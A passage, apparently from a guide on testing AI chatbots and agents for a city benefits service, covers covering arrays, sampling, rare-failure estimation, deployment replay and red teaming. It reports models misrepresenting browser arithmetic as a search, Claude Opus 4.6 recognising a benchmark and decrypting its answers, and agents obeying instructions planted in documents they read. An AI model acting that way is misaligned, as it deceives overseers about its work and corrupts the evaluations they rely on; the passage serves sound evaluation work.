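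NIST calls this pattern the *interaction rule*. Its page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes tests of all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but adds that they cannot guarantee finding every defect.

The evidence is limited because error reports include only failures that someone has encountered. A failure that needs eight particular conditions may go undiscovered for years. Kuhn and colleagues found that failures in products already on sale were no harder to trigger than those in software still under development, which is some reassurance that long use doesn't reveal many complicated faults. But the medical study left out 233 of 342 recalls because the reports lacked detail, and complicated failures are probably harder to describe. Kuhn calls the combined data "certainly not conclusive" in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*.

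### Does the rule hold for learned models?

The interaction rule has a good explanation in ordinary software. Programmers write instructions such as "if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300, do this", and a fault inside that instruction appears only when both conditions are met. They rarely write instructions with seven conditions, so few faults depend on that many.

A language model has no such instructions. Every word of a message can slightly affect the answer, so there is no comparable reason to expect its failures to depend on only two or three conditions. Lanus and Freeman point out in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that AI is usually unnecessary when a single feature is enough to predict the right output, so people use learned models for problems where combinations of features matter.

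Lanus and Freeman describe evidence that combinations matter in training data too. A model trained to recognise aircraft in images of Southern California did worse on images of Northern California, but a model trained on the northern images did not do worse on the southern ones. The northern images covered more of the pairs of conditions in the southern images than the southern images covered of the northern pairs. In another experiment, a model that read handwritten digits did better on images whose combinations of features had all appeared in its training data. A tester could therefore look for combinations missing from the training data, although few outsiders can inspect a commercial language model's training data. The experiments don't show how many conditions must combine to cause a typical failure.

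*TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing neural networks, similarly criticises earlier work for using covering arrays to produce varied inputs without modelling how the conditions jointly affect behaviour.

Even if the rule doesn't hold, higher coverage might still mean finding more faults. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) checked this for eight conventional programs, including the Linux kernel. The researchers built 295,624 sets of tests and compared each set's coverage with the share of known faults it found. Coverage was a useful predictor overall, but the strength of the relationship, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1, ranged from near zero to about 0.95 depending on the scenario. For the search tool Grep, it was 0.95 when the researchers varied the first 80% of the parameters and 0.39 when they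 varied all of them.

None of the eight programs contains a learned model. For three of them, the researchers also counted a fault as found whenever a test included a combination known to trigger it. That is reasonable for software that fails every time those conditions occur, but it would overstate detection for a chatbot that fails one time in five. The city should therefore treat coverage as a record of what it has tried and not assume that 100% pairwise coverage finds most of the chatbot's faults.

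The city could check the assumption on a small scale by picking four parameters, running all 256 combinations several times each, and counting how many of the failures a pairwise set would have found. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, used a similar method, running a complete library of tests and then checking which failures a smaller covering set would have missed.

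### Does rewording change the answer?

A covering array specifies conditions but not the wording of the messages. The best-known evidence that wording can matter is the 76-point swing that Sclar and colleagues found, but it comes from a 2023 model.

Recent results are mixed. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares language models with people who answered surveys. When the questions were reworded, people gave the same answer about 85% of the time, the model Scout about 90%, and eight other models 100%. Reversing the order of the options on a question about interest in politics changed the share choosing a given answer by 4.4 percentage points among people, by half a point or less for three of the models, and by 10.6 points for Mistral. This suggests that many current models give stable answers to multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't show whether their longer advice is stable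 or correct.

Larger changes to a prompt can still matter. In the triage study described earlier, switching from patient-style messages to an exam-style format lowered five models' accuracy by about six points. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) compares several strategies for prompting models to write software tests. The choice of strategy usually changed a model's success at finding faults by less than four points, but by up to ten for Claude Opus. These are differences between averages, which can stay steady while individual answers change between right and wrong.

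Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes directly in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of four that differ slightly in names, order or layout, which should not affect the difficulty. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

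The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. If a model answers a question correctly $c$ times out of six, the chance that four tries picked from those six are all correct is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

The family's score is the product of this value across the four questions. Suppose a model gets three questions right every time and the fourth right five times out of six. Its ordinary accuracy is 23 out of 24, or 96%, but its family score is 5/15, or 33%.

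The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and their average family score was 85.8%. If their errors had been spread evenly and independently over the questions, the score would have been about 60%, so the errors must be concentrated in certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions it got right only on some tries.

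The results count against treating the questions in a family as an equivalence class. Among the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. A tester who had tried only one of those three would have wrongly concluded that the whole family was safe. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined. These shared failures seem more likely to come from a condition that nobody had listed as a parameter than from chance.

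These figures overstate the problem for everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had got wrong. Most of the errors also involved images, and the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on text-only families. People made mistakes too, and got the original question in each family right 90.8% of the time. But the city may well choose a cheaper model than the ones at the top of the table. GPT-6 Luna, a small model, was right 74.8% of the time on a single try and had a family score of 25.6%.

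### Varying answers, costly judging and rare combinations

When a chatbot's answers vary, one test per combination is weak evidence. Suppose the chatbot fails 20% of the time when a Somali speaker gets outdated documents. In the 30-test array, a pair appears about twice on average, and the chance that the chatbot passes both tests is 64%. If the city ran each test 14 times, for a total of 420 runs, the chance of missing the problem would fall below 5%.

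Another option is to use a stronger array. In the 657-test array, which covers all combinations of four values, every pair of values appears at least 16 times under different surrounding conditions. If the tests are independent, the chance of missing the same problem is below 3%. Repeating one message shows how much the answer varies by chance, while a stronger array tests more varied messages. The results of *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that this variety is valuable, since repetition added almost nothing for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and had a 97.5% chance of getting the same question right four times in a row.

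More tests produce more answers to judge, and the tests are of little use without a way to tell whether the answers are right. Testers call this the *oracle problem*. A benefits officer who spent five minutes on each of 657 answers would need about 55 hours. Some of this work is easy to automate. A program can check whether a referral reached the mailbox or whether the chatbot quoted the current income limit, and a benefit calculator can supply the right amount when the facts are complete.

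*Metamorphic testing* can help when nobody knows the right answer. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) describes how testers check a relationship between outputs instead of each output separately. For example, the same facts in English and Polish should lead to the same advice, and adding an irrelevant detail, such as the name of the resident's cat, should not change it. If the two answers disagree, at least one is wrong, but both could be wrong even when they agree, so an expert still needs to check some answers.

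A second language model can also judge the answers. Kelly and colleagues used one, and a further model reviewed the answers it marked wrong and flagged only 3% as possibly right. That review couldn't reveal wrong answers that the judge had accepted. The questions also had short, definite answers, which are easier to mark than advice to a frightened tenant.

The hardest failures to test for are those that need many conditions at once. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker describe tests of software that warns pilots of possible collisions, run on 41 versions with deliberately inserted faults. Pairwise tests found only 53% of the faults, while tests of all combinations of up to five values found all of them. For the chatbot, covering all combinations of five values would take at least 1,024 tests and probably several thousand.

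The most harmful failures in the earlier chatbot example occurred under six conditions: a threatened eviction, a resident in crisis, most facts missing, no documents found, permission to pass cases to staff, and nobody checking. About one random test in 4,096 would meet all six. A 30-test pairwise array would almost certainly omit this combination, and even if it were included, the chatbot would fail only one time in ten.

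But someone who works backwards from the loss of a home can specify this combination without waiting for an array to produce it, and test it a hundred times. The city can also merge parameters that it suspects interact. If it treats language and distress as one parameter with 16 values, pairwise coverage will include every combination of language, distress and any third condition, and will require at least 64 tests. *M$^3$-Test* points out that, in general, an array's guarantees depend on how testers divide conditions into parameters.

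Learned models may also show more early signs of a problem than ordinary programs do. A fault in a program can stay hidden until the fifth condition is present, whereas a chatbot may get gradually worse as facts go missing and messages become more confused. If so, a few extra errors under two of the conditions are a reason to test with the others added. Nobody has shown how often chatbots degrade this way, so the possibility is a reason to read the failures in a pairwise test closely, but not to skip the combinations the city already knows are dangerous.

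## Sampling conditions to estimate failure rates

A covering array includes about as many tests in Somali as in Polish, regardless of how many residents write in each language, so the share of tests the chatbot fails is not its failure rate in use. To estimate that rate, the city must choose tests in proportion to how often each kind of conversation occurs, or correct for the difference afterwards.

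The city may also want to find faults to repair, or to show that a terrible failure is very rare, and each of these aims needs its own sample.

| Aim | What to test | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the failure rate in use | Conversations drawn at random from real use | An average rate with a margin of error |
| Find any failure | Cases that seem likely to go wrong | Examples to repair |
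| Bound a rare, severe failure | Many cases in which that failure could occur | An upper limit on its rate |

If testers search for failures, the share of attempts that produce one will make the chatbot look much worse than it is. But if they sample only ordinary use, they may never see the conversation that leads to a tenant losing their home. In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) criticised machine-learning researchers for the second mistake. Most test scores give every example equal weight, so common cases dominate, and a system that is right 99% of the time can have severe faults in the remaining 1%.

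### What a clean run of tests allows

Suppose the chatbot fails in a share $p$ of conversations. It then passes $n$ independent, randomly chosen tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

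$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the city can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. At that rate, the chatbot could still fail in 100 of the city's 100,000 conversations a year. If a national government used the chatbot for 20,000 conversations a day, it could fail 20 times a day at the same rate.

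Testers can also use the rule in reverse to choose a sample size. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. If one failure appears in $n$ tests, the upper limit rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, and if two appear, it rises to about $6.3/n$.

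Published AI results often leave out this uncertainty. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 200 papers from leading conferences on language and image processing and found that most reported single figures without error bars.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If a contractor writes 30 messages and rewords each one 100 times, the 3,000 tests may provide much less information than 3,000 separate conversations, because the versions share most of their content. The calculation also assumes that the judge notices every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to $6/n$.

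A random sample with no failures gives even less information about a severe failure that can occur only in rare conversations. In the earlier example, 500 of the 100,000 conversations a year involved a threatened eviction. A random sample of 3,000 would include about 15 of these. If the chatbot handled all 15 correctly, its failure rate in eviction cases could still be as high as 18%, or 90 failures a year. If the city instead used all 3,000 tests on realistic eviction cases and found no failures, the rate could be at most 0.1%, or one failure every two years.

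### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

The number of tests becomes impractical when the acceptable failure rate is tiny. Two papers made this argument about safety-critical software in 1993. In one, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software such as aircraft controls, where a common target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a single copy would have to run for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without such a failure to show that the software meets this target. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years.

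Building two versions that each fail once in 30,000 hours and multiplying their failure rates would avoid this only if the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can establish this independence without the same impossible amount of testing. The city's opening question and eviction classifier raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record implies about the future. If an evaluator starts with no view about the failure rate and then sees $t$ hours without a failure, the chance of no failure in the next $s$ hours is

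$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

After a period without failures, the chance of another failure-free period of the same length is only one half. For the national chatbot, 3,000 tests without a failure would give about an even chance of no failures in the next 3,000 conversations, which would take less than four hours. An evaluator can be more confident with good evidence from elsewhere, such as a proof about part of the code, but most of the confidence then comes from that evidence rather than the tests.

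Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in a 2016 RAND Corporation report. The United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that an automated fleet's death rate was no higher, a company would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. If the company updated the software partway through, the earlier miles might no longer count.

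Despite these results, testing is still useful for the chatbot. A limit of one wrong answer in 1,000 may be good enough for questions about which papers to send, and the city can run enough tests to check it. But testing can't show that a missed eviction will happen only once in a century, so the city needs other protection, such as the out-of-hours phone line.

### Weighting the groups correctly

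When failure rates differ between groups of conversations, *stratified sampling* makes better use of a fixed number of tests. The tester samples each group separately and then combines the results according to each group's share of real use. If group $g$ has share $W_g$ and failure rate $f_g$, the overall rate is

$$F = \sum_g W_g f_g$$

Suppose 90% of the chatbot's conversations are routine and fail 0.1% of the time, while the other 10% are difficult and fail 5% of the time. The true failure rate is then $0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 0.59\%$. A contractor who runs equal numbers of both and averages the results will report 2.55%, over four times too high. One who tests only routine conversations will report 0.1%, about a sixth of the true rate.

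The tester can sample equal numbers of conversations from each group as long as they apply the weights afterwards. With 1,000 conversations drawn at random, the margin of error is about 0.47 percentage points. With 500 from each group and the correct weights, it is about 0.31 points, which is as precise as a random sample of 2,300. The estimate is more precise because more of the tests use difficult conversations, where the results vary most.

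This method has two weaknesses. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 500 routine tests will probably contain no failures. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.6% for routine conversations, which is higher than the chatbot's true overall failure rate. The estimate also depends on having the right weights. If difficult conversations are actually 20% of use, the overall rate is 1.08%, and more testing within the groups will not reveal the mistake.

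### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* extends the same correction to individual test points. The tester draws test points from a distribution $q(x)$ that favours likely failures, instead of from the deployment distribution $p(x)$. Each result then gets the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, which undoes the favouritism:

$$F = \sum_x p(x) f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h_i$$

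Here $h_i$ is 1 if test $i$ fails and 0 if it passes. In the example with 500 tests from each group, a failure has a weight of $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ in a difficult conversation and $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ in a routine one. If 25 difficult tests and one routine test fail, the estimate is $(25 \times 0.2 + 1.8)/1{,}000 = 0.68\%$.

The estimate becomes unreliable when a few tests have very large weights. Suppose a tester spends 990 of the 1,000 tests on difficult conversations and only ten on routine ones. Each routine test now has a weight of 90. About 99 times in 100, none of the ten routine tests fails, and the estimate is about 0.5%. About 1 time in 100, one of them fails, and the estimate jumps to about 9.5%. The average over many repetitions is still the correct 0.59%, but the city will run the test only once. A common warning sign is a low *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of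 the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 12, compared with the 1,000 tests actually run.

If the tester runs no routine tests, the estimate will be wrong even when averaged over many repetitions, because every kind of case that could fail must have some chance of being drawn. A simple safeguard is to draw half the tests from ordinary use and half from the suspicious conditions, which keeps every weight at or below 2.

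Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to a model's answers instead of to users' questions. They first showed that checking only one answer per question can miss harmful ones. They gave five models 313 harmful requests and checked each model's most likely answer to each request. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

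Drawing so many answers takes a lot of compute, so the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by adjusting its internal activity while it wrote. This version produced harmful answers far more often. They weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the unsafe one. The resulting estimates generally matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Mixing the original model into the unsafe one kept the weights from getting too large, much as drawing half the tests from ordinary use does.

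The comparison did not cover the smallest estimates, because Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer. By the rule of three, such a request could still produce harmful answers up to 0.03% of the time. One of their published estimates, for the model Phi-4, is $5 \times 10^{-12}$, which is too small to verify by direct sampling. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which the city probably won't have.

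Their test of wording is more directly useful to the city. They had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful answers. Even a very precise failure rate for one message can therefore be a poor estimate of the risk when another resident words the same request differently.

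### Forecasting failures that have not appeared

Some researchers try to estimate the probability of a behaviour that never occurs in the test. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so researchers with access to those probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular answer even if the model would almost never give it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They looked at how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries grows. Let $Q(n)$ be the value that only one query in $n$ exceeds. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory, which people also use to forecast floods, suggests that for many distributions

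$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive constants. The researchers estimated them from the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extended the curve to larger numbers of queries.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, for a tenfold increase in $n$. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, it will be about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although a tester who collected one answer to each of the original 1,000 queries would almost certainly not have seen it.

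Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten with the highest probabilities.

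A forecast that may be off by a factor of ten is imprecise, but it can still distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a thousand. The main weakness is the assumption that later queries will resemble the test queries. Attackers learn what works, and residents facing a new housing law will ask new questions. Jones and colleagues did not study such changes, and their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Most of their experiments also measured the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, and so missed other wordings that give the same information.

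Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods against known probabilities. They used models small enough to run on about 4.3 billion random inputs each, and counted how often each model produced a particular next word. They picked words with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, then used each method to estimate those probabilities from about 65,000 runs, too few for most of the words to appear even once.

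Importance sampling did best. The researchers also tried a method that splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns $n$ real runs into $n^2$ artificial ones, but it is accurate only if the two parts vary independently. To score an estimate $\hat{p}$ of a true probability $p$, they used

$$\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - 1$$

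which is zero for a perfect estimate and penalises low estimates more than high ones. On the largest model, the best method averaged 1.48, the score for an estimate 11 times too high or 3.8 times too low. Guessing the same number for every word averaged 2.62, equivalent to 36 times too high or 5.3 times too low. So the best method helped, but it was far from precise.

Even that result makes the methods look somewhat better than they are. Many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, which makes the score infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a formula they had fitted using the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They repeated the comparison with a score that stays finite at zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the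 rarest words, while the recombination method usually gave estimates that were too high. Their own method was less biased and generally did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method did best because it tended to overestimate. The city would probably also prefer a method that tends to overestimate the chance of a missed eviction hearing.

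Parulekar and Liu's method approaches a rare event in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use the same idea without looking inside the model. One of the failures they study is an answer that is far too long. Suppose that 10% of random prompts produce more than 500 words. The tester keeps those prompts and makes small random changes to them, discarding any change that brings the answer back under 500 words. If 10% of the new set produce more than 1,500 words, the tester keeps those and repeats the process. If 10% of the next set exceed 5,000 words, the probability that a random prompt produces an answer that long is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$. Each stage needs only enough prompts to measure a rate of about 10%.

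Eshra and colleagues tried this on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found severe behaviour in all of them with as few as 200 evaluations. But they generated the prompts by turning random numbers into strings of word fragments, which may not resemble anything a resident would type. They warn that the results are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. Working in stages also requires near misses to start from. An answer can be somewhat too long, but a referral either reaches the officers' mailbox or doesn't, so the tester would have no intermediate stage to use.

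### Replaying real conversations

A company that already has users can take test cases from their conversations. OpenAI described an early version of this approach in December 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

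The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about tool use. The share of replies with each fault is the forecast of how often the new model will show that fault after release. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

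According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be forecast as 15 or about 7. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between two models, the forecast direction was correct 84% of the time.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared replaying conversations with a simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replaying conversations was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its overall score was no better. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half. These kinds matter most for a decision to release a model, although nobody knows beforehand which they will be.

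The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the users were now the same, any remaining difference had to come from the test setup. This difference explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

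Tools make replaying harder because a test must not delete real files or, in the city's case, send officers fake referrals. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools. They gave it a copy of the code from the time of the session, the original conversation and examples of past tool responses. A third model, asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Without the extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

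OpenAI says replaying cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Replaying also tests a single reply, so it doesn't show what a resident would do after reading that reply.

Privacy rules limit which conversations a company can use. OpenAI removed identifying details, reported only totals, and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out business customers, "temporary" chats and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. These limits are sensible, but they change the sample. People may choose temporary chats for their most sensitive questions, and a conversation in which a tenant uploads a landlord's letter would be missing. In a city, removing names may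 not be enough, because an officer might recognise a family from its size, its street and the date of its hearing.

Outsiders usually can't see private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll, who work on the same project at OpenAI, tried replaying about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, which is surprisingly good for such old conversations. But for misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for other kinds. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two messages from the user, so they show little about how an agent behaves on its fortieth step.

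Before the launch, the city has no chatbot logs, but it could ask residents for permission to use their past e-mails to the benefits office. These would be a better starting point than invented messages, though people may write differently to a chatbot. After the launch, the city could replay recent conversations whenever the contractor proposes a new model.

### What red teaming can show

One successful attack by a red team proves that a failure can happen. The share of attempts that succeed is a poor estimate of how often it will happen, because the attackers chose messages they thought likely to work. A skilled team will have a higher success rate than a careless one against the same chatbot.

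OpenAI's figures show how far apart the two rates can be. Besides replaying random conversations, the company tests its models on difficult prompts, which it picks from real conversations because they led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues give both results for GPT-5.4:

| Kind of content | Failures on difficult prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
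| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

The model failed two and a half times as often on difficult prompts about violence as on those about sexual content, but in real use, failures with sexual content were eight times as common as failures with violence. It passed every difficult prompt about extremism, yet failed on extremism in about five of every 100,000 real replies. Changes in the failure rate on difficult prompts can also mislead. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, that rate rose from 1.8% to 4.1% for violent wrongdoing, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

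Red teaming can, in principle, be used to estimate a failure rate. Wu and Hilton point out that any method of finding failures can become a form of importance sampling if the tester can calculate the weights. The weights depend on how likely an ordinary user is to write each message and how likely the red team was to try it, and nobody knows either probability when a person invents the attacks.

A failure rate from ordinary use is also the wrong measure when the users are attackers, because attackers do not choose their messages at random. A fraudster may be able to make the chatbot reveal another resident's address even if only one random message in ten million would do so. It is more useful to know how much time and skill the attack takes, which a red team can help estimate.

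For accidental failures, the city can use red teaming to find a problem and then sample real conversations to estimate how common it is. Suppose a tester finds that the chatbot misses eight out of ten eviction threats when tenants describe them informally, as in "they want me out by Friday". The city reads 2,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds six (0.3%) with similar wording. If that rate holds across 100,000 conversations a year, there would be about 300 such messages and 240 missed threats. Because the sample contains only six examples, the number of messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 110 to 650, but even the lowest figure would mean nearly 90 missed threats a year.

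## Conditions that change during testing and use

The estimate of 240 missed eviction threats a year assumes that residents will keep writing as they do now, and that the chatbot will treat them as it treated the testers. To allow for change, every part of the formula for expected harm needs a date, $t$:

$$E[H_t] = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}_t} p_t(x)\, f_t(x)\, c_t(x)$$

If the contractor adds a tool that books appointments, the parameter space $\mathcal{X}_t$ gains conditions that nobody has tested. If the city closes its phone line, the deployment distribution $p_t(x)$ changes because people who used to call now type. The failure rate $f_t(x)$ can change too, for example if the system saves notes from earlier conversations and reuses them. The city could not detect changes that happen in June by taking a larger sample in March.

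### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

*Agents*, which choose their own steps towards a goal and act through tools, can change in more ways than a chatbot that only answers questions. Suppose the city turns its chatbot into an agent that decides which documents to read, remembers returning residents, fills in forms and passes parts of a job to other agents.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), Richard, Frase and colleagues examined whether established testing methods suit such systems. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and identified eight assumptions underlying these practices. They argue that agents weaken all eight.

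| Assumption | What testers take for granted |
|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort behaviour into classes and test an example of each |
| Known inputs | They can specify the inputs when they design the test |
| Fixed connections | The tools and services the system uses are settled before release |
| Repeatability | Repeated runs are independent samples from one stable process |
| Current evidence | Old results stay valid until someone announces a change to the system |
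| Stable objective | The system keeps pursuing the goal it had when they designed the test |
| Composability | Parts behave in the whole system much as they did alone |
| Supervision | A person understands the system and has the time and authority to stop it |

The review is about military command, but the same assumptions matter in a benefits office. One of them is bounded behaviour. An agent works in a series of steps, and the result can be correct even if one of the steps was bad. The agent might open the file of a neighbour with the same surname and still calculate the right benefit, and a tester who checked only the amount would miss this. Similar requests can also have very different consequences. Two residents might ask the agent to update their address, but one has moved to another city, so her claim should end.

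The inputs are harder to specify because the agent chooses some of them. A tester can keep the resident's question about a second job the same, but the agent may open this year's rules on one run and an old newsletter on the next. This variation makes it harder to find the cause of a failure. If messages in Somali lead the agent to different documents from messages in English, a tester who compares the two languages is also comparing two sets of documents. The documents may also contain instructions that the model follows, such as "treat this claim as closed" in a landlord's letter.

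An agent's search can also lead it to the test's answers. The BrowseComp benchmark tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers have leaked into papers and blog posts, where a model can find them while searching. In some cases, Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A score from those runs doesn't measure the skill the benchmark is supposed to test.

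An agent's connections to other systems can change after testing. If the contractor links the agent to the court calendar in May, the test results from April no longer describe the system in use. Retesting may take little extra work, since a covering array needs only a few more tests when one parameter is added. But someone has to tell the tester about the new link, and some agents can acquire tools or helpers while they run.

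Repeated runs provide less information when they influence one another. Suppose the city runs 300 conversations without a failure, in 30 groups of ten, and the agent carries its notes from one conversation to the next within each group. If $m$ is the size of a group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group, the effective number of independent tests is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

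With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 conversations provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 5.5%, instead of 1%. Mistakes can also build up within a single run. If each of 20 steps goes right 99% of the time and nothing corrects an error, only 82% of runs will be free of errors.

Memory also makes test results go out of date without anyone noticing. Suppose the agent saves an officer's careless remark that students never qualify, and repeats it to students for months. The version number hasn't changed, so a rule that requires new tests after each software release wouldn't apply. The city could stop the agent from saving notes, but it may have bought the agent partly for its ability to remember residents.

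The last three assumptions can fail in the same office. An agent told to clear a backlog may start to favour quick refusals. A correct referral can still go to a mailbox that nobody opens until Monday. An officer who receives a finished form may not know which documents the agent used to complete it.

Richard and colleagues say that they mostly inferred these problems from the properties of agents and of testing methods. They ran no experiments, and most of the literature they used is older than today's agents. They also read only public documents, so some organisations may already have better methods. Their review is a good list of things to check, but it doesn't show how often tests of agents are misleading. The city can measure some of this itself by giving the agent the same request 50 times and recording which documents the agent opens, to learn how much the inputs vary.

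### How a deployment changes its own conditions

Experience with a chatbot can change how people use it, even if the chatbot itself stays the same. Some residents will learn which facts to include, which should reduce the failure rate. Others may stop using the chatbot after receiving bad advice, and the failure rate in the logs will then fall because the people it served worst have left.

Staff may check less carefully once they are used to seeing good answers. Suppose officers read every reply before it goes out, and catch 90% of the wrong ones in the first month but only 60% a year later. The share of wrong replies that reach residents rises from 10% to 40%, so four times as many people get bad advice from the same chatbot.

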